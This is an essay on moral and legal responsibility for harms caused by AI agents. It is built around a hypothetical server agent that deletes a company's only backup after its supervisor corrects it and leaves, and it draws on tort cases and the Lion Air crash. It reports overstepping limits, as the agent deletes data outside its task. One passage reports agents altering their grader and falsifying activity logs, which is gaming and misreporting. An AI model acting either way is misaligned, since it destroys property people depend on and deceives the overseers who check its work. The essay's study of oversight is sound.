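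Prosecutors treated Uber and the driver differently. In March 2019, a county attorney announced that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser crime of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. Her ability to prevent the death can't fully explain the difference, because Uber could also have prevented it, for example by keeping a second person in the car.

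### Answering for an earlier choice

When the alert sounded, the safety driver could do almost nothing. If she is to blame for the death, it is because she had already chosen to look away. Under the principle philosophers call tracing, a person who lacks control or knowledge at the moment of harm can still be responsible if that lack results from an earlier choice made with adequate control and knowledge. The standard example is a drunk driver, who can't steer properly at the time of the crash but could have decided not to drink. Another is John, who threw away the treadmill's operating booklet unread and then started the machine in ignorance.

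Tracing needs a link between the earlier choice and the later harm, and most philosophers take that link to be foreseeability. The drunk driver could foresee a crash. Manuel Vargas, in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), objected that in many ordinary cases people couldn't have foreseen the result. He imagined Jeff, an awkward fifteen-year-old who notices that the popular boys are jerks and deliberately becomes one. Years later, as a manager, Jeff lays off employees in a cruel and thoughtless way. He seems blameworthy for how he treats them. But his behaviour comes from a character he formed as a boy, and no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs.

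Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in *The Truth about Tracing* (2009) that Vargas describes the outcome too precisely. Jeff couldn't have foreseen that he would mistreat those particular employees, but he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. This seems right about Jeff, but almost any outcome is foreseeable if described vaguely enough. Everyone who starts an AI agent can foresee that "something may go wrong", and if that were sufficient, every operator would be responsible for every accident their agent caused.

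In the server case, a fair description of the outcome is that the agent, if left alone, would delete something valuable outside the archives. This is more specific than "something goes wrong" but less specific than "the agent deletes the only backup at 14:20". Whether the overseer could have foreseen that outcome depends on what she could easily find out. If she had asked for 500 gigabytes and the screen showed that the archives held only 300, she would have had good reason to expect the agent to look elsewhere, and she had just seen the kind of folder it would choose. If the screen had instead shown 800 gigabytes of archives, and most of them turned out to be locked, it would have been much harder for her to foresee that the agent would look elsewhere.

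Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers' oversight of coding agents begins as early as configuration and planning. A judge can therefore also consider what the supervisor did before 13:50, including whether she checked the agent's permissions. But she knew less when she made those earlier choices. She had no particular reason to distrust this agent at 13:50, though she did by 13:58.

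Matt King, in *Traction without Tracing* (2014), argues that control-based theories can do without tracing altogether. This view is attractive partly because the earlier conduct is often already a fault. Drinking before a drive, for example, is reckless whether or not anyone gets hurt. A judge can therefore ask how careless it was to leave the agent running, given what the supervisor knew at 14:00. This avoids some awkward questions about the link between choice and harm. It also implies that two supervisors who leave in identical circumstances are equally careless, even if only one loses her backup. That is plausible, though most people would still expect the one who lost the backup to explain the loss and help repair it.

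### The supervisor who left for a meeting

Suppose the supervisor left at 14:00 for a meeting. She could have pressed the stop button in a second and restarted the agent when she came back, so the meeting does little to explain why she left the agent running. A judge who overlooks this option might treat her decision as a choice between attending the meeting and watching the agent, and excuse her if attendance was compulsory.

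Which of her choices to examine depends on when she learned of the meeting. If it had been in her calendar since the morning, she started an agent with the power to delete, knowing she would have to leave ten minutes later. That is fairly close to the drunk driver's case, because she arranged in advance to be absent when she might be needed. Her decision at 13:50 is still less serious than his, because most such runs end without harm and she hadn't yet seen the agent make a mistake. If her manager called her away without warning at 13:59, nothing she did at 13:50 counts against her, and she can be faulted only for not pressing the button. She might have had a few seconds to think of it, and forgetting under that kind of pressure is a smaller fault than deciding to take the risk.

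She could also have taken a laptop to the meeting. If she had set a sound alert for when the agent left the archives, she would have had three minutes to excuse herself and stop it. Without an alert, she would have been dividing her attention between the agent and her colleagues. She might well have felt that she was still supervising, but the experiments on watching give little reason to think she would have caught the deletion.

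Finally, her employer may have forbidden her to stop the job, perhaps because the server needed the space by 14:30. In that case, she had the means to stop the agent but not the authority, and whoever sent her to the meeting and made the rule had given her a task she couldn't perform. She could still have told someone before she left that the agent had already picked the wrong folder once.

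## What a person owes after starting to correct

Suppose a colleague who has nothing to do with the agent passes the supervisor's empty desk at 13:58. He sees that the agent is about to delete the customer records, types "not that folder, use the old archives" and walks on. If he had typed nothing, few people would blame him for the later loss of the backup. It would be odd if helping made him more responsible. Yet people also tend to think that someone who takes on a job should finish it. The supervisor's position is different because she started the agent.

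### Ending one's own aid

Most people think it is harder to justify doing harm than allowing it. Woollard (2012), in *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, illustrates this with a rescuer driving two badly injured men to hospital. The rescuer may drive past a third man trapped in the path of a boulder, but may not push the boulder onto him to clear the road. Ending aid is harder to classify because it can require an action, such as removing a safety net, but the danger comes from elsewhere.

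Jeff McMahan addressed this problem in *Killing, Letting Die, and Withdrawing Aid* (1993). On his view, as Woollard explains it, a person who removes a protection merely allows the harm if he provided that protection himself and it either had not yet taken effect or still needed more from him. Otherwise, he does the harm.

In one of McMahan's examples, someone jumps from a burning building towards a net a firefighter has set up. If the jumper's enemy takes the net away, he kills the jumper. If the firefighter moves it to another building to catch two other people, he only lets the jumper die, because he supplied the net and it hadn't yet caught anyone. To rule out the enemy's malice as the explanation for this difference, Woollard imagines a private citizen who moves a net to save his wife. He allows the jumper's death if the net is his own, but does harm if it belongs to the jumper, although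 his motive is the same.

Another pair of examples, retold in Lange's *On Fetal Rights*, shows why it matters whether aid requires continued effort from the person providing it. A man plugs a crack in a dyke with his finger. After several hours he is bored and hungry and has failed to alert anyone, so he pulls his finger out, and the flood kills several people. McMahan counts this as letting them die. In the other case, a man repairs a pipe that is about to leak poison into someone's water, then comes back and removes the repair. He kills the person who drinks the water. Both men had provided protection that was working, but only the repair would have held without further effort.

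The supervisor gave two kinds of protection, and the server might have had a third that someone else provided.

| Protection | Who provided it | Already working at 14:00? | Needs more from her? | Ending it would be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The instruction "not that folder" | The supervisor | Yes, for the customer records | No, unless compaction removes it | Doing harm |
| Her watch | The supervisor | Not yet, for the backup | Yes, every minute | Allowing harm |
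| A technical block on deleting backups | The IT department | Yes | No | Doing harm |

By leaving, she only stopped watching. On McMahan's account she therefore allowed the loss of the backup, just as she would have if she had never watched. But if she had typed "use whatever you need" on her way out and the agent had gone back to the customer records, she would have been like the man who removes his own repair from the pipe.

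Persson and Savulescu (2005), in *McMahan on the Withdrawal of Life-Prolonging Aid*, object that McMahan's distinction between killing and letting die depends on moral judgements it was supposed to avoid. McMahan counts a life-support machine as needing more from its provider, even if it runs by itself, when it uses resources that properly belong to the provider. The distinction then depends partly on what the provider is entitled to do. Persson and Savulescu think that switching off such a machine causes the patient's death, though it may be permissible. Their objection to the theory is serious, but it doesn't change the result for the supervisor. Their own test depends on what would have happened if the person had made no decision at all, for instance because she was unconscious. If the supervisor had fainted at 14:00, the agent would still have deleted the backup, so she allowed the loss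 on their test too.

McMahan's 1993 account covers only people who didn't cause the need for aid, so it can cover the passing colleague but not the supervisor, who set the agent running. Persson and Savulescu report that McMahan elsewhere treats the withdrawal of aid as letting die even when the same person created the danger, though creating the danger may then turn out to be a killing. On that view, the supervisor allowed the loss when she left, and if she did harm, she did it by making the request at 13:50.

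Aid can also create a new need. Persson and Savulescu describe a drug to which a patient's body adapts so completely that stopping it causes a fatal shock. They hold that whoever stops the drug kills the patient, and Bronner (2016), in *The Total Artificial Heart and the Dilemma of Deactivation*, agrees. Something similar would happen if the supervisor turned off the agent's approval prompts, intending to check each deletion herself, and then left. The server would depend on her checks because she had removed the prompts.

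Calling the supervisor's departure "allowing" doesn't settle how serious it was. McMahan holds that a mother who doesn't feed her baby lets it die, and that people say she killed it because what she did was as wrong as killing. The quotation page *doing and allowing* reproduces a passage in which he also doubted that the way someone brings about an outcome could matter more than the outcome itself. The mother's conduct is so bad because she owed the baby food. We therefore need to ask what the supervisor owed, and US tort law has a rule about when helping creates a duty.

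### The undertaking rule

The common law generally doesn't require people to protect strangers from dangers they didn't create. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of US law by the American Law Institute, describes an exception for people who undertake to help. Section 323, which a Kansas court set out in *Cunningham v Braum's Ice Cream*, covers anyone who undertakes, paid or unpaid, to provide a service that he should recognise as necessary to protect another person or that person's things. He must use reasonable care, and he is liable for physical harm that results from not doing so if his carelessness increased the risk or the other person was harmed because they relied on him.

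Section 324 of the Restatement covers taking charge of a helpless person. A helper who stops is liable if stopping leaves that person worse off than when the helper took charge. A server isn't a helpless person, so the section applies only by analogy, but it is the Restatement's closest match for someone who starts to help and then leaves.

Section 324A extends the rule to third parties, such as the customers whose records are on the server. *Roe v Kansas Dept of SRS* quotes the first two of its three alternative grounds: the helper's carelessness increased the risk, or the helper had taken over a duty that someone else owed to the third party. The third is reliance by the third party or the person who received the service. The second ground fits the supervisor best. If her employer owes its customers care over their records and has given her the job of watching the agent, she may owe them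 that care even if nobody relied on her correction. The passing colleague hasn't taken over any such duty.

The duty covers only what the person undertook to do. The colleague undertook at most to keep the agent away from one folder, and he succeeded. If the supervisor undertook to oversee the whole job, she stopped partway through. Deleting data may not count as physical harm to "things", so the rule may be a better guide to what she owed than to whether a claim would succeed.

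Whether carelessness "increased the risk" depends on what it is compared with. Almost all careless help increases the risk compared with careful help, but much of it doesn't compared with no help at all. For English law, Leggatt and Burrows (2024), in *Tindall and another v Chief Constable of Thames Valley Police*, compared what happened with what would have happened if the defendant had never begun the activity. In an earlier case they discuss, a fire brigade turned off a burning building's sprinklers and was liable for the building's destruction because it would have survived with the sprinklers on. In a related case, another brigade left without checking nearby premises, where a fire later broke out, and was not liable because its visit had made nothing worse.

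This comparison could count against the passing colleague if the server later fails, because his correction may have led the agent to the backup. But the undertaking rule applies only if he was careless, and steering an agent away from live customer records was not careless.

### When colleagues stand down

Correcting an agent can keep other people from stepping in to stop it. Suppose an administrator receives an alert at 13:57 that the agent has opened the customer folder. He is about to press his own stop button when he sees the supervisor's correction in the shared log. He assumes she is dealing with the agent and closes the alert. When she leaves at 14:00, nobody is watching, and the server is less safe than if she had never sent the correction.

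*Tindall* concerned a similar sequence of events. Early on 4 March 2014, Martin Kendall skidded off an English road on black ice. He waved at passing traffic to warn drivers, then rang the police. Officers arrived, put out a "slow" sign and swept up debris. After Kendall left in an ambulance, the officers left too and took the sign with them. Within half an hour, a driver lost control on the same ice and hit Malcolm Tindall's car head-on, killing both men. Tindall's widow argued that the police had made the road more dangerous, because Kendall would have kept warning drivers if they hadn't come.

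Leggatt and Burrows accepted the principle behind her argument, that someone who deters another helper can owe a duty to the person who needed the help. The court also assumed that the arrival of the police alone had caused Kendall to stop. Her claim still failed because the police saw him only as an injured motorist, and nothing showed that they knew or should have known that he would otherwise have warned drivers.

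In the server case, the answer therefore depends on what the supervisor knew. If she knew that the administrator received the same alerts and would normally act on them, she should have realised that her correction might lead him not to act. If she didn't know that anyone else was watching, she is in the same position as the police. Section 324A's reliance ground doesn't mention such knowledge, though a US court might reach a similar result by asking whether the harm was foreseeable.

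An explicit assurance makes the case much stronger. *Beury v. Hicks* went to a jury on the reliance ground after Mrs Hicks testified that she had told tree trimmers she was worried about a tree. They told her not to worry and said someone would check it the following summer if it had no leaves. A message from the supervisor to her team saying "I've got this" would have much the same effect. The administrator could reasonably conclude from the bare correction in the log that the customer folder was safe, but he had little reason to think the supervisor would stay until the agent finished.

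### Whether the rule teaches people not to help

The main objection to such duties is that they penalise people for helping. If the passing colleague knows that typing one line could make him responsible for the rest of the run, he may pretend not to have noticed the problem. English courts have taken this objection seriously. In a passage that Leggatt and Burrows quote, a judge said it would be strange to hold a careless rescuer liable for the death of a man who would have drowned if nobody had tried to save him.

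The undertaking rule partly answers the objection, because it doesn't make a helper responsible for everything that follows. A colleague who corrects the agent and moves on owes nothing further unless he carelessly makes things worse or leads others to rely on him. He can prevent that reliance by adding "I'm not watching this" to his message. But he may not know the law, and fear of a vague responsibility could discourage him from correcting the agent as much as a real duty would.

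Legislators have responded to the same worry with Good Samaritan statutes, which every US state has in some form. These generally protect people who help in good faith in an emergency from being sued for ordinary carelessness, but not for gross negligence. Most were written for medical emergencies, so they would rarely cover someone correcting software. A company could adopt a similar rule by promising not to discipline employees for a reasonable attempt to correct an agent that isn't theirs. That seems sensible, since the company gets another person checking the agent at no extra cost.

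The objection is much weaker for the supervisor, because her duty to watch began before she corrected anything. Leggatt and Burrows give the example of a driver who parks without applying the handbrake. This failure is part of the activity of driving, even though it looks like a mere omission, and the car would not have rolled away if nobody had driven it there. Leaving an agent unattended is likewise part of the activity of running it. Keeping quiet at 13:58 would not have freed the supervisor from her duty. If she had watched the agent delete the customer records without stepping in, she would have had more to answer for, because she would have let an obvious mistake go ahead.

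Her correction therefore changed what the duty required, though it didn't create the duty. Before 13:58, occasional checks might have been enough. After the agent's first mistake, she also had to deal with the risk of another before leaving. How much blame she deserves for leaving anyway is a separate question that depends on how likely and how serious the harm was.

### What discharges the duty

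The supervisor could leave before the agent finished, as long as she first ended her duty to watch it. The simplest way to do that was to stop the task and confirm that it had stopped.

If the job had to continue, she could have checked what the agent would do if the archives didn't free enough space. She could have compared their size with the target and told the agent to stop when they were empty. Since an agent can lose or contradict an instruction, it would have been safer to remove its permission to delete anything else. It would then have been reasonable to leave, even though the agent had already made one mistake, because another mistake couldn't have deleted the backup.

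Her other option was to hand the monitoring to a named person. The *Tindall* case shows how a handover can fail. One of the officers asked the control centre for a gritting lorry but didn't say it was urgent. A disciplinary tribunal found that the officer, who didn't know whether a gritter was on its way, should have reassessed the situation and done more. The inquest jury said the police should have stayed until the gritters arrived. A message to a team channel asking someone to "keep an eye on the server" has the same weakness, because each reader can assume another will do it. The supervisor needed one colleague to accept the job. That colleague needed a working stop button and the authority to use it, and needed to know that the agent had already tried to delete the customer records.

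If nobody was free to take over and she couldn't stop the agent, she could at least have told the administrator she was leaving. That wouldn't have fulfilled her duty to oversee the run, but he would no longer have been relying on her, and he could have reopened the alert he had closed.

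## Dividing responsibility among operator, deployer and developer

The server agent could delete the only backup because someone at the company had given its account permission to delete anything on the server. The supervisor didn't make that decision and may not have known about it. Her employer also decided who would watch the agent, and the developer decided what would happen when she typed a message or pressed the stop button.

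People are used to dividing responsibility for cars by role. According to *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the maker is responsible for a car's technical safety, the driver for driving, the mechanic for maintenance and the public authorities for the roads. The roles around AI agents are less settled. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) raises but does not answer the question of whether an agent's act should count against its owner or against the developers who gave it unrestricted access to a computer.

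The table lists the decisions that most affect whether a correction works.

| Decision | Operator | Deployer | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Approves or refuses actions during the run | Sets what the agent's account can delete | Sets the defaults, and whether deletions need confirmation |
| Staffing | Chooses when to start the run and whether to stay | Assigns someone to watch and keeps that person free | States how much supervision the agent needs |
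| Stopping | Presses stop, or only types a message | Tests the stop button and gives the overseer authority to use it | Determines whether stop ends a running command and reaches sub-agents |
| Reporting | Sets alerts and reads them | Keeps the logs and decides who receives alerts | Determines whether the agent reports that it has left the folder it was given |

One person can be both operator and deployer, as Summer Yue was when she ran OpenClaw on her own computer for her own email. There can also be several developers, for example one company that trained the model and another that wrote the program around it.

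*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that users often can't tell whether an agent has a defect, and couldn't alter the agent if they did. It connects this with a theory that places liability on whoever could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. In the server case, who that is depends on whether we consider one run or many. In this run, the supervisor could have avoided the loss most easily, by pressing a button. Across all the runs of all the developer's customers, making the agent ask before deleting a backup would probably cost less than having thousands of people watch for it. That is a good reason to hold the developer to a high standard, but it doesn't cancel the case for holding the supervisor liable, because the supervisor knew, as the developer could not, that this agent had just chosen the customer records.

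The deployer's decisions can be the hardest to trace to a person. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares handing control to an agent with granting a power of attorney, which must be in writing, name a person, set limits and be revocable. It claims that control handed to agents today has none of these features, which is too sweeping, since a company can list and revoke an account's permissions. But the claim comes close to describing the server case, where the permission to delete had no limits and only the change history would show who granted it.

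### Whether people and machines form a team

In February 2016 one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus, and Google accepted some of the responsibility. Three months later a man died when his Tesla, in autopilot mode, hit a truck. Tesla said that the customer is "always in control and responsible". In *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, Nyholm (2017) starts from these two crashes and argues that such cases are best understood as collaboration between people and machines, with the people in charge.

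On Nyholm's account, an automated car pursues goals, follows rules and defers to someone who can stop it, but it isn't a responsible agent because it can't defend its conduct or respond to criticism. He compares it to a small child. A child who plays with its toys while a parent looks on is acting alone. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to make sure it does so properly, the two are acting together, even though the child does most of the work. Nyholm then imagines an adult and a child robbing a bank together. The robbery is the adult's idea and the child holds the gun, but the adult is the one responsible. He concludes that people are likewise responsible for what their machines do, because they initiate, supervise and manage it.

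The supervisor started the run, watched it for a while and redirected it, so she is an obvious candidate for responsibility under Nyholm's model. The developer is also a candidate if it monitors the agent and keeps updating it.

The bank robbery example makes this look simpler than it is, because the adult wanted the bank robbed, while the supervisor didn't want the backup deleted. A closer comparison is a parent who sends a child to rake leaves and goes indoors. The child then pulls up the neighbour's flowers. The parent may well be to blame for leaving the child alone, but not as a partner in pulling up the flowers.

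One critic of Nyholm accepts that the human supervises the machine but denies that the two collaborate. On Michael Bratman's account of shared action, two people do something together only if each intends that they do it, each intends this because of the other's intention and in a way that fits the other's plans, and both know all of this. An automated car can do its job without meeting these conditions. The car's goal is to reach an address, the passenger's is to use the car to get home, and neither has to intend that the two of them drive home together. The same is true of the server agent, which only needs a target for free space.

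This critic treats the machine as an instrument that happens to be an agent, like a guard dog or a plough horse. People already have standards for such instruments. Whoever trains and sells a dog must prepare it for the job, make it reasonably controllable and warn buyers of the risks, while its user must know those risks and protect bystanders. The standards for AI should be stricter, since designers and users have more control over a machine than over an animal.

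On this view, the supervisor resembles a handler whose dog snaps at a visitor. She calls it off, sees it lie down, and goes to lunch, leaving it loose in the yard. The handler is responsible for leaving it loose, her employer for putting the dog in a yard full of visitors, and the breeder for selling it without a warning if it was known to snap. This seems a better model than collaboration because it bases responsibility on what each person did wrong and doesn't require the agent to share anyone's plans.

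Kropp and Renner (2026), in *Automation, Co-Agency, and Distributed Responsibility*, reject both models. They argue that people and machines produce actions jointly, so nobody can attribute responsibility to separate actors. Their example is a boy with a compulsion to wash his hands, who might wear a wristband that signals when his stress rises. His therapists depend on his parents, on technicians and on sensor data that they can't check themselves. Applying this view to the server case means examining the whole arrangement, including the broad permission, the meeting and the missing alert. That would help a company prevent the next loss, but it would do little to help a judge decide whether the supervisor should have pressed stop. Kropp and Renner also keep a separate, backward-looking notion of accountability for whoever must answer for the consequences, so their view may leave more room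 for individual blame than its main thesis suggests.

### When the people involved share no plan

How the people involved relate to one another may be unclear even when each person's relation to the machine is clear. Nyholm admits that it is hard to divide responsibility when an owner tells a car where to go and the manufacturer determines how it drives. He proposes five questions for finding the people who are most responsible. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the server case, with an added administrator who receives alerts and has a stop button.

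| Nyholm's question | Answer at 14:20 |
|---|---|
| Under whose supervision is the machine operating? | The supervisor's by assignment, but nobody's in fact |
| Who can take over or stop it? | The administrator |
| Whose preferences does it follow? | The supervisor's on freeing space, the developer's on what to do when short of it |
| Who is best placed to observe it? | The administrator, through the log |
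| Who understands how it works? | The developer |

Another critic replies that the answers can point to different people, as they do here, and that the list gives no way to choose between them. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a legal proposal with the same weakness. The proposal would identify the person behind an agent by their involvement, supervisory power and direct control, but a manager can have the most power while a subordinate has the most involvement.

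The critic adds that people who share no plan can't simply be held responsible as a team. The supervisor and the developer's engineers have never met, and they weren't working together to delete a backup. Holding one person responsible for everything may assign more blame than that person's actions warrant, but if everyone takes a small share, the total may seem too small for the harm.

Finding that an engineer was careless doesn't make the supervisor any less careless, so blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided between them. Large harm can also occur when each person was only slightly at fault. It can still be hard to find out who decided what, but better records could supply the missing evidence. Dividing responsibility becomes difficult again when people have to assign numerical shares, for instance to split a payment.

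Sometimes a group is at fault although none of its members is. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that writers use "responsibility gap" for this situation too. Suppose a technician gave the agent's account broad access for an earlier job that needed it, and a manager scheduled the meeting without knowing that a run was under way. Both acted reasonably given what they knew. The company that deployed the agent can still be at fault for having no procedure to withdraw the access or to tell managers about runs. In that case the company should be held responsible, and a judge shouldn't blame an employee in its place.

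### The responsibility-gap argument

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that society might have to choose between banning learning machines and accepting that nobody is responsible for some of what they do. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) restates his argument for AI agents. Manufacturers are normally responsible for defects in their products, but an agent's developer can't predict its actions. The user can't predict them either, because an error, a flaw in the agent's training or hostile instructions planted by a third party may make it depart from the request. The agent itself can't be held responsible because it has no legal personality or intent. An agent may therefore cause harm for which nobody is responsible.

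Robert Sparrow argued similarly about autonomous weapons in 2007. In Nyholm's summary, Sparrow excuses the programmers because they can't fully control or predict the weapon, and the commanding officers because their orders don't fully determine what it does. He also argues that holding the weapon responsible makes no sense, because it can't suffer punishment.

Nyholm answers that unpredictability alone excuses nobody. Someone who uses equipment that runs on a randomising program, knowing that it is dangerous, is responsible for the harm it does. A supervisor who cleared a server with a script that deleted folders at random would plainly be to blame, even though she could not have predicted which folders it would delete. Nyholm thinks a responsibility gap could arise only if the machine acted independently of everyone, as when people lose control of it altogether.

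The instrument view leads to a similar denial by distinguishing two meanings of "unpredictable". If nobody can say how a machine will behave, using it for a dangerous task is reckless. If people have tested it and merely can't rule out every harm, it resembles any other risky tool. If everyone took proper care and harm still occurred, it was an accident, and nobody needs to answer for it.

The server case as described contains no responsibility gap on either view, since the supervisor, the deployer and the developer each had some chance to prevent the loss and some reason to take it. A gap would require removing every fault. Suppose the supervisor checked the size of the archives and handed the run over to a colleague with a working stop button, the company limited the account to the archives, and the developer tested the agent thoroughly. The agent then found an unknown flaw in the access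 system and deleted the backup within a second. This looks like an accident, but some people would still feel that somebody should answer for it, because the deletion resulted from a search for space and not from a random fault. Nyholm discusses John Danaher's term for part of this reaction, a "retribution gap", in which people want to punish someone and nobody is a suitable target. Wanting to punish someone doesn't show that anyone deserves punishment. An insurance scheme could pay for the company's lost backup without blaming anybody.

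The "unknown flaw" version also becomes less plausible as experience accumulates. *Who Can Say No?* reports that in July 2026 agents under evaluation altered the program that graded them and falsified their own activity logs. Once such behaviour is public, a developer can hardly claim that nobody could have foreseen an agent working around a limit, even if nobody could have foreseen how.

### Whether the agent should bear a share

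If the agent itself could be responsible, there would be no responsibility gap. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) distinguishes two views on whether it could be. Some hold that an AI system could qualify as a moral agent if its organisation were complex enough to support rationality, interaction and moral judgement. Others hold that current systems don't qualify because they lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act *for* reasons rather than merely in line with them.

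*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) belongs to the second camp, arguing that moral responsibility requires the ability to bear commitments and that a language model, which generates probable next words, lacks it. Yue's agent, for example, promised not to repeat its mistake, but the promise was only text that the program could later delete. A defender of the first camp might answer that human commitments also depend on memory, but others can still reproach a person for forgetting a promise, while reproaching the agent would only add more text to its input.

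It is also unclear what "the agent" would refer to if one blamed it. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asks whether all versions of a machine should answer for what a single one did. If the server agent's model runs for a thousand companies and one run deletes a backup, "the agent" could mean that run, every copy or the model itself. The paper also suggests that people might treat agents first as artifacts, then as minors and only later as responsible individuals, which seems a sensible order.

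The more practical argument for giving the agent a share of responsibility is that sometimes no person can be held responsible for a harm. An owner may die while the agent keeps running, or may hide behind anonymous shell companies. For such cases, *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends ways to hold the agent itself, or an entity associated with it, accountable. Waltermann (2021), in *On the legal responsibility of artificially intelligent agents*, argues that nothing in the nature of law prevents this, because legal responsibility is a social construction that needn't match any deeper fact about agency.

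Waltermann argues that the law can hold a machine and the people behind it responsible together, in reply to the many people who worry that developers and deployers would hide behind a responsible machine. She is right that one doesn't exclude the other, but giving the agent a share of the responsibility would have no effect unless somebody gave it money to pay with, and then that person or company would in effect be paying. Giving the agent a share also doesn't help in the server case, where the operator, the deployer and the developer are all known. The company may decide to stop using the agent, but that would be a decision about a tool rather than a way of holding the agent responsible.

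### Meaningful human control

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a different way to connect machines with responsible people. In 2018 they set out two conditions for a system to be under meaningful human control, which *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026) states clearly. The first, tracking, requires that the system respond demonstrably to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people. The second, tracing, requires a link between the way the system decides and the technical and moral understanding of at least some of the people involved. That person must grasp both what the system can do and their own responsibility for it. (This isn't the kind of tracing that links a harm to a person's earlier choice.)

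According to *Human-controllable AI* (2025), the conditions extend Fischer and Ravizza's theory of guidance control. That theory requires a person's own decision-making to respond to reasons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require something similar of a machine and the people behind it together. Both conditions are necessary. *The Journal of Prompt-Engineered (Moral) Philosophy* (2025) quotes Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven as denying meaningful control to untraceable systems "no matter how intelligent and reason-responsive they may be".

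The tracking condition doesn't require anyone to be watching. An agent that reliably stopped before destroying anything irreplaceable could meet it unsupervised, and close supervision doesn't satisfy it if the agent ignores what matters to the overseer. The supervisor's departure at 14:00 therefore doesn't settle whether the run was under meaningful control.

A judge can test for tracking by asking whether the agent's behaviour would change if the reasons did. If the company had kept three other copies of the backup, there would have been little reason to spare this one. If the agent would have deleted it whether or not other copies existed, its behaviour didn't track the reason that mattered. It probably would have, since nothing suggests that it checked. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that an agent can track a person's immediate reasons perfectly and fail to track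 her more distant ones. The server agent followed the instruction to leave the customer folder alone, but not its aim of keeping the company's data safe.

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* observes that the framework leaves open whose reasons count. A manager who needs the space by 14:30 has a reason to want the agent to work quickly, while the customers have reason to prefer caution. The paper describes an argument that the relevant reasons are the ones people ought to act on, not simply the ones that move them. If so, an agent could obey the manager perfectly and still not be under meaningful control.

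Tracing requires somebody who understood what this agent might do on this server, and apparently nobody understood enough. The developer's engineers knew that the agent looks for more space when it runs short, but not that the server held a single backup. The technician who set the permissions may have known about the backup but not about the task. The supervisor knew the task and, after 13:58, had seen how badly the agent could choose, but she may not have known that it could reach the backup.

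Under this framework, someone is still responsible even if no one had any control at 14:20. If a system must be traceable to someone who understands it, whoever put the agent to work without such a person made a mistake before the run began. That was mainly the deployer, which could have briefed the supervisor or limited the account. The developer shares the fault if it sold the agent without explaining how it behaves when short of space.

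### Lion Air flight 610

On 29 October 2018, a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Indonesia's Lion Air crashed into the sea soon after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. This account relies mainly on the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. The aircraft had a system called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow. It did this by adjusting the trim, the angle of the horizontal part of the tail. MCAS was fixed automation, not AI, and could not learn or plan. The case is relevant because people repeatedly corrected an automatic system, and it resumed each time.

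The left sensor was faulty, and its reading differed from the right sensor's by about 21 degrees. KNKT's log shows MCAS activating 21 times in just over five minutes while the captain was flying, usually for three to seven seconds. The crew countered every activation by trimming the nose up. MCAS kept activating because these corrections changed the trim but not the sensor reading.

At 23:30:48 by the recorder's clock, the captain asked the first officer to take over. The first officer accepted six seconds later, and the log records no explanation of the trimming between the request and his acceptance. Over the next minute, MCAS trimmed the nose down for about 23 seconds in all, and the first officer trimmed it up for about 10. He pulled on the control column with up to 103 pounds of force. The recording ended at 23:31:54.

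The crew of the aircraft's previous flight, the day before, had survived the same fault. Anchorage Daily News (2019) reported that a third pilot, travelling in the cockpit, seems to have been crucial to finding the solution. The captain used a pair of switches to cut electrical power to the trim. When he restored the power, the nose went down again, so he cut it off for good and the crew trimmed by hand. In the terms of the server case, he took over. The crew of flight 610 made repeated corrections, but these didn't amount to a takeover because MCAS still determined when the next one would be necessary.

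KNKT states that its report is not meant to imply blame or liability. Its findings identify what contributed to the accident, and a judge would have to establish something further about each one before holding anyone responsible. The middle column gives the investigators' findings, and the last column gives what seems to follow from them about blame.

| Party | What the investigators found | What bears on blame |
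|---|---|---|
| Boeing (developer) | MCAS relied on one sensor, and an alert for disagreeing sensors didn't work on this aircraft | Boeing had found out about the missing alert and left it for a later update |
| Lion Air (deployer) | The first officer's training records showed repeated handling problems, and extra briefings hadn't cured them | Whether managers knew that the briefings weren't working |
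| Previous captain | His log entry omitted the uncommanded nose-down trim and his use of the switches | He had a duty to report them, but didn't understand how the faults were connected |
| Maintenance engineer | He left out a leak test that the procedure required | The test would not have revealed the faulty sensor |
| Crew of flight 610 | They didn't discuss the previous problems before departure, and couldn't complete the checklist they chose | They had about six and a half minutes after MCAS first activated, and no guidance on it |

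The engineer's case shows that a person can be at fault without being causally responsible for the outcome. He skipped a required step, so he is open to criticism, but neither of the procedures for the faults in the log included a check of the sensor's values. The aircraft would have left with the same sensor even if he had done everything they required.

The previous captain is the closest match for an overseer who corrects an agent and moves on. He solved the problem for his own flight, but somebody returned the switches to normal after landing, and the next crew took over the aircraft without knowing what he had learned. Anchorage Daily News reported that he should also have turned back and landed as soon as possible. KNKT found no such instruction in the three checklists he used, though it calls his decision to continue highly unusual. His incomplete report seems the more serious failing,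 because it deprived the engineer and the next crew of their best warning. A supervisor who tells nobody that the agent tried to access the customer records creates the same risk for whoever runs it next.

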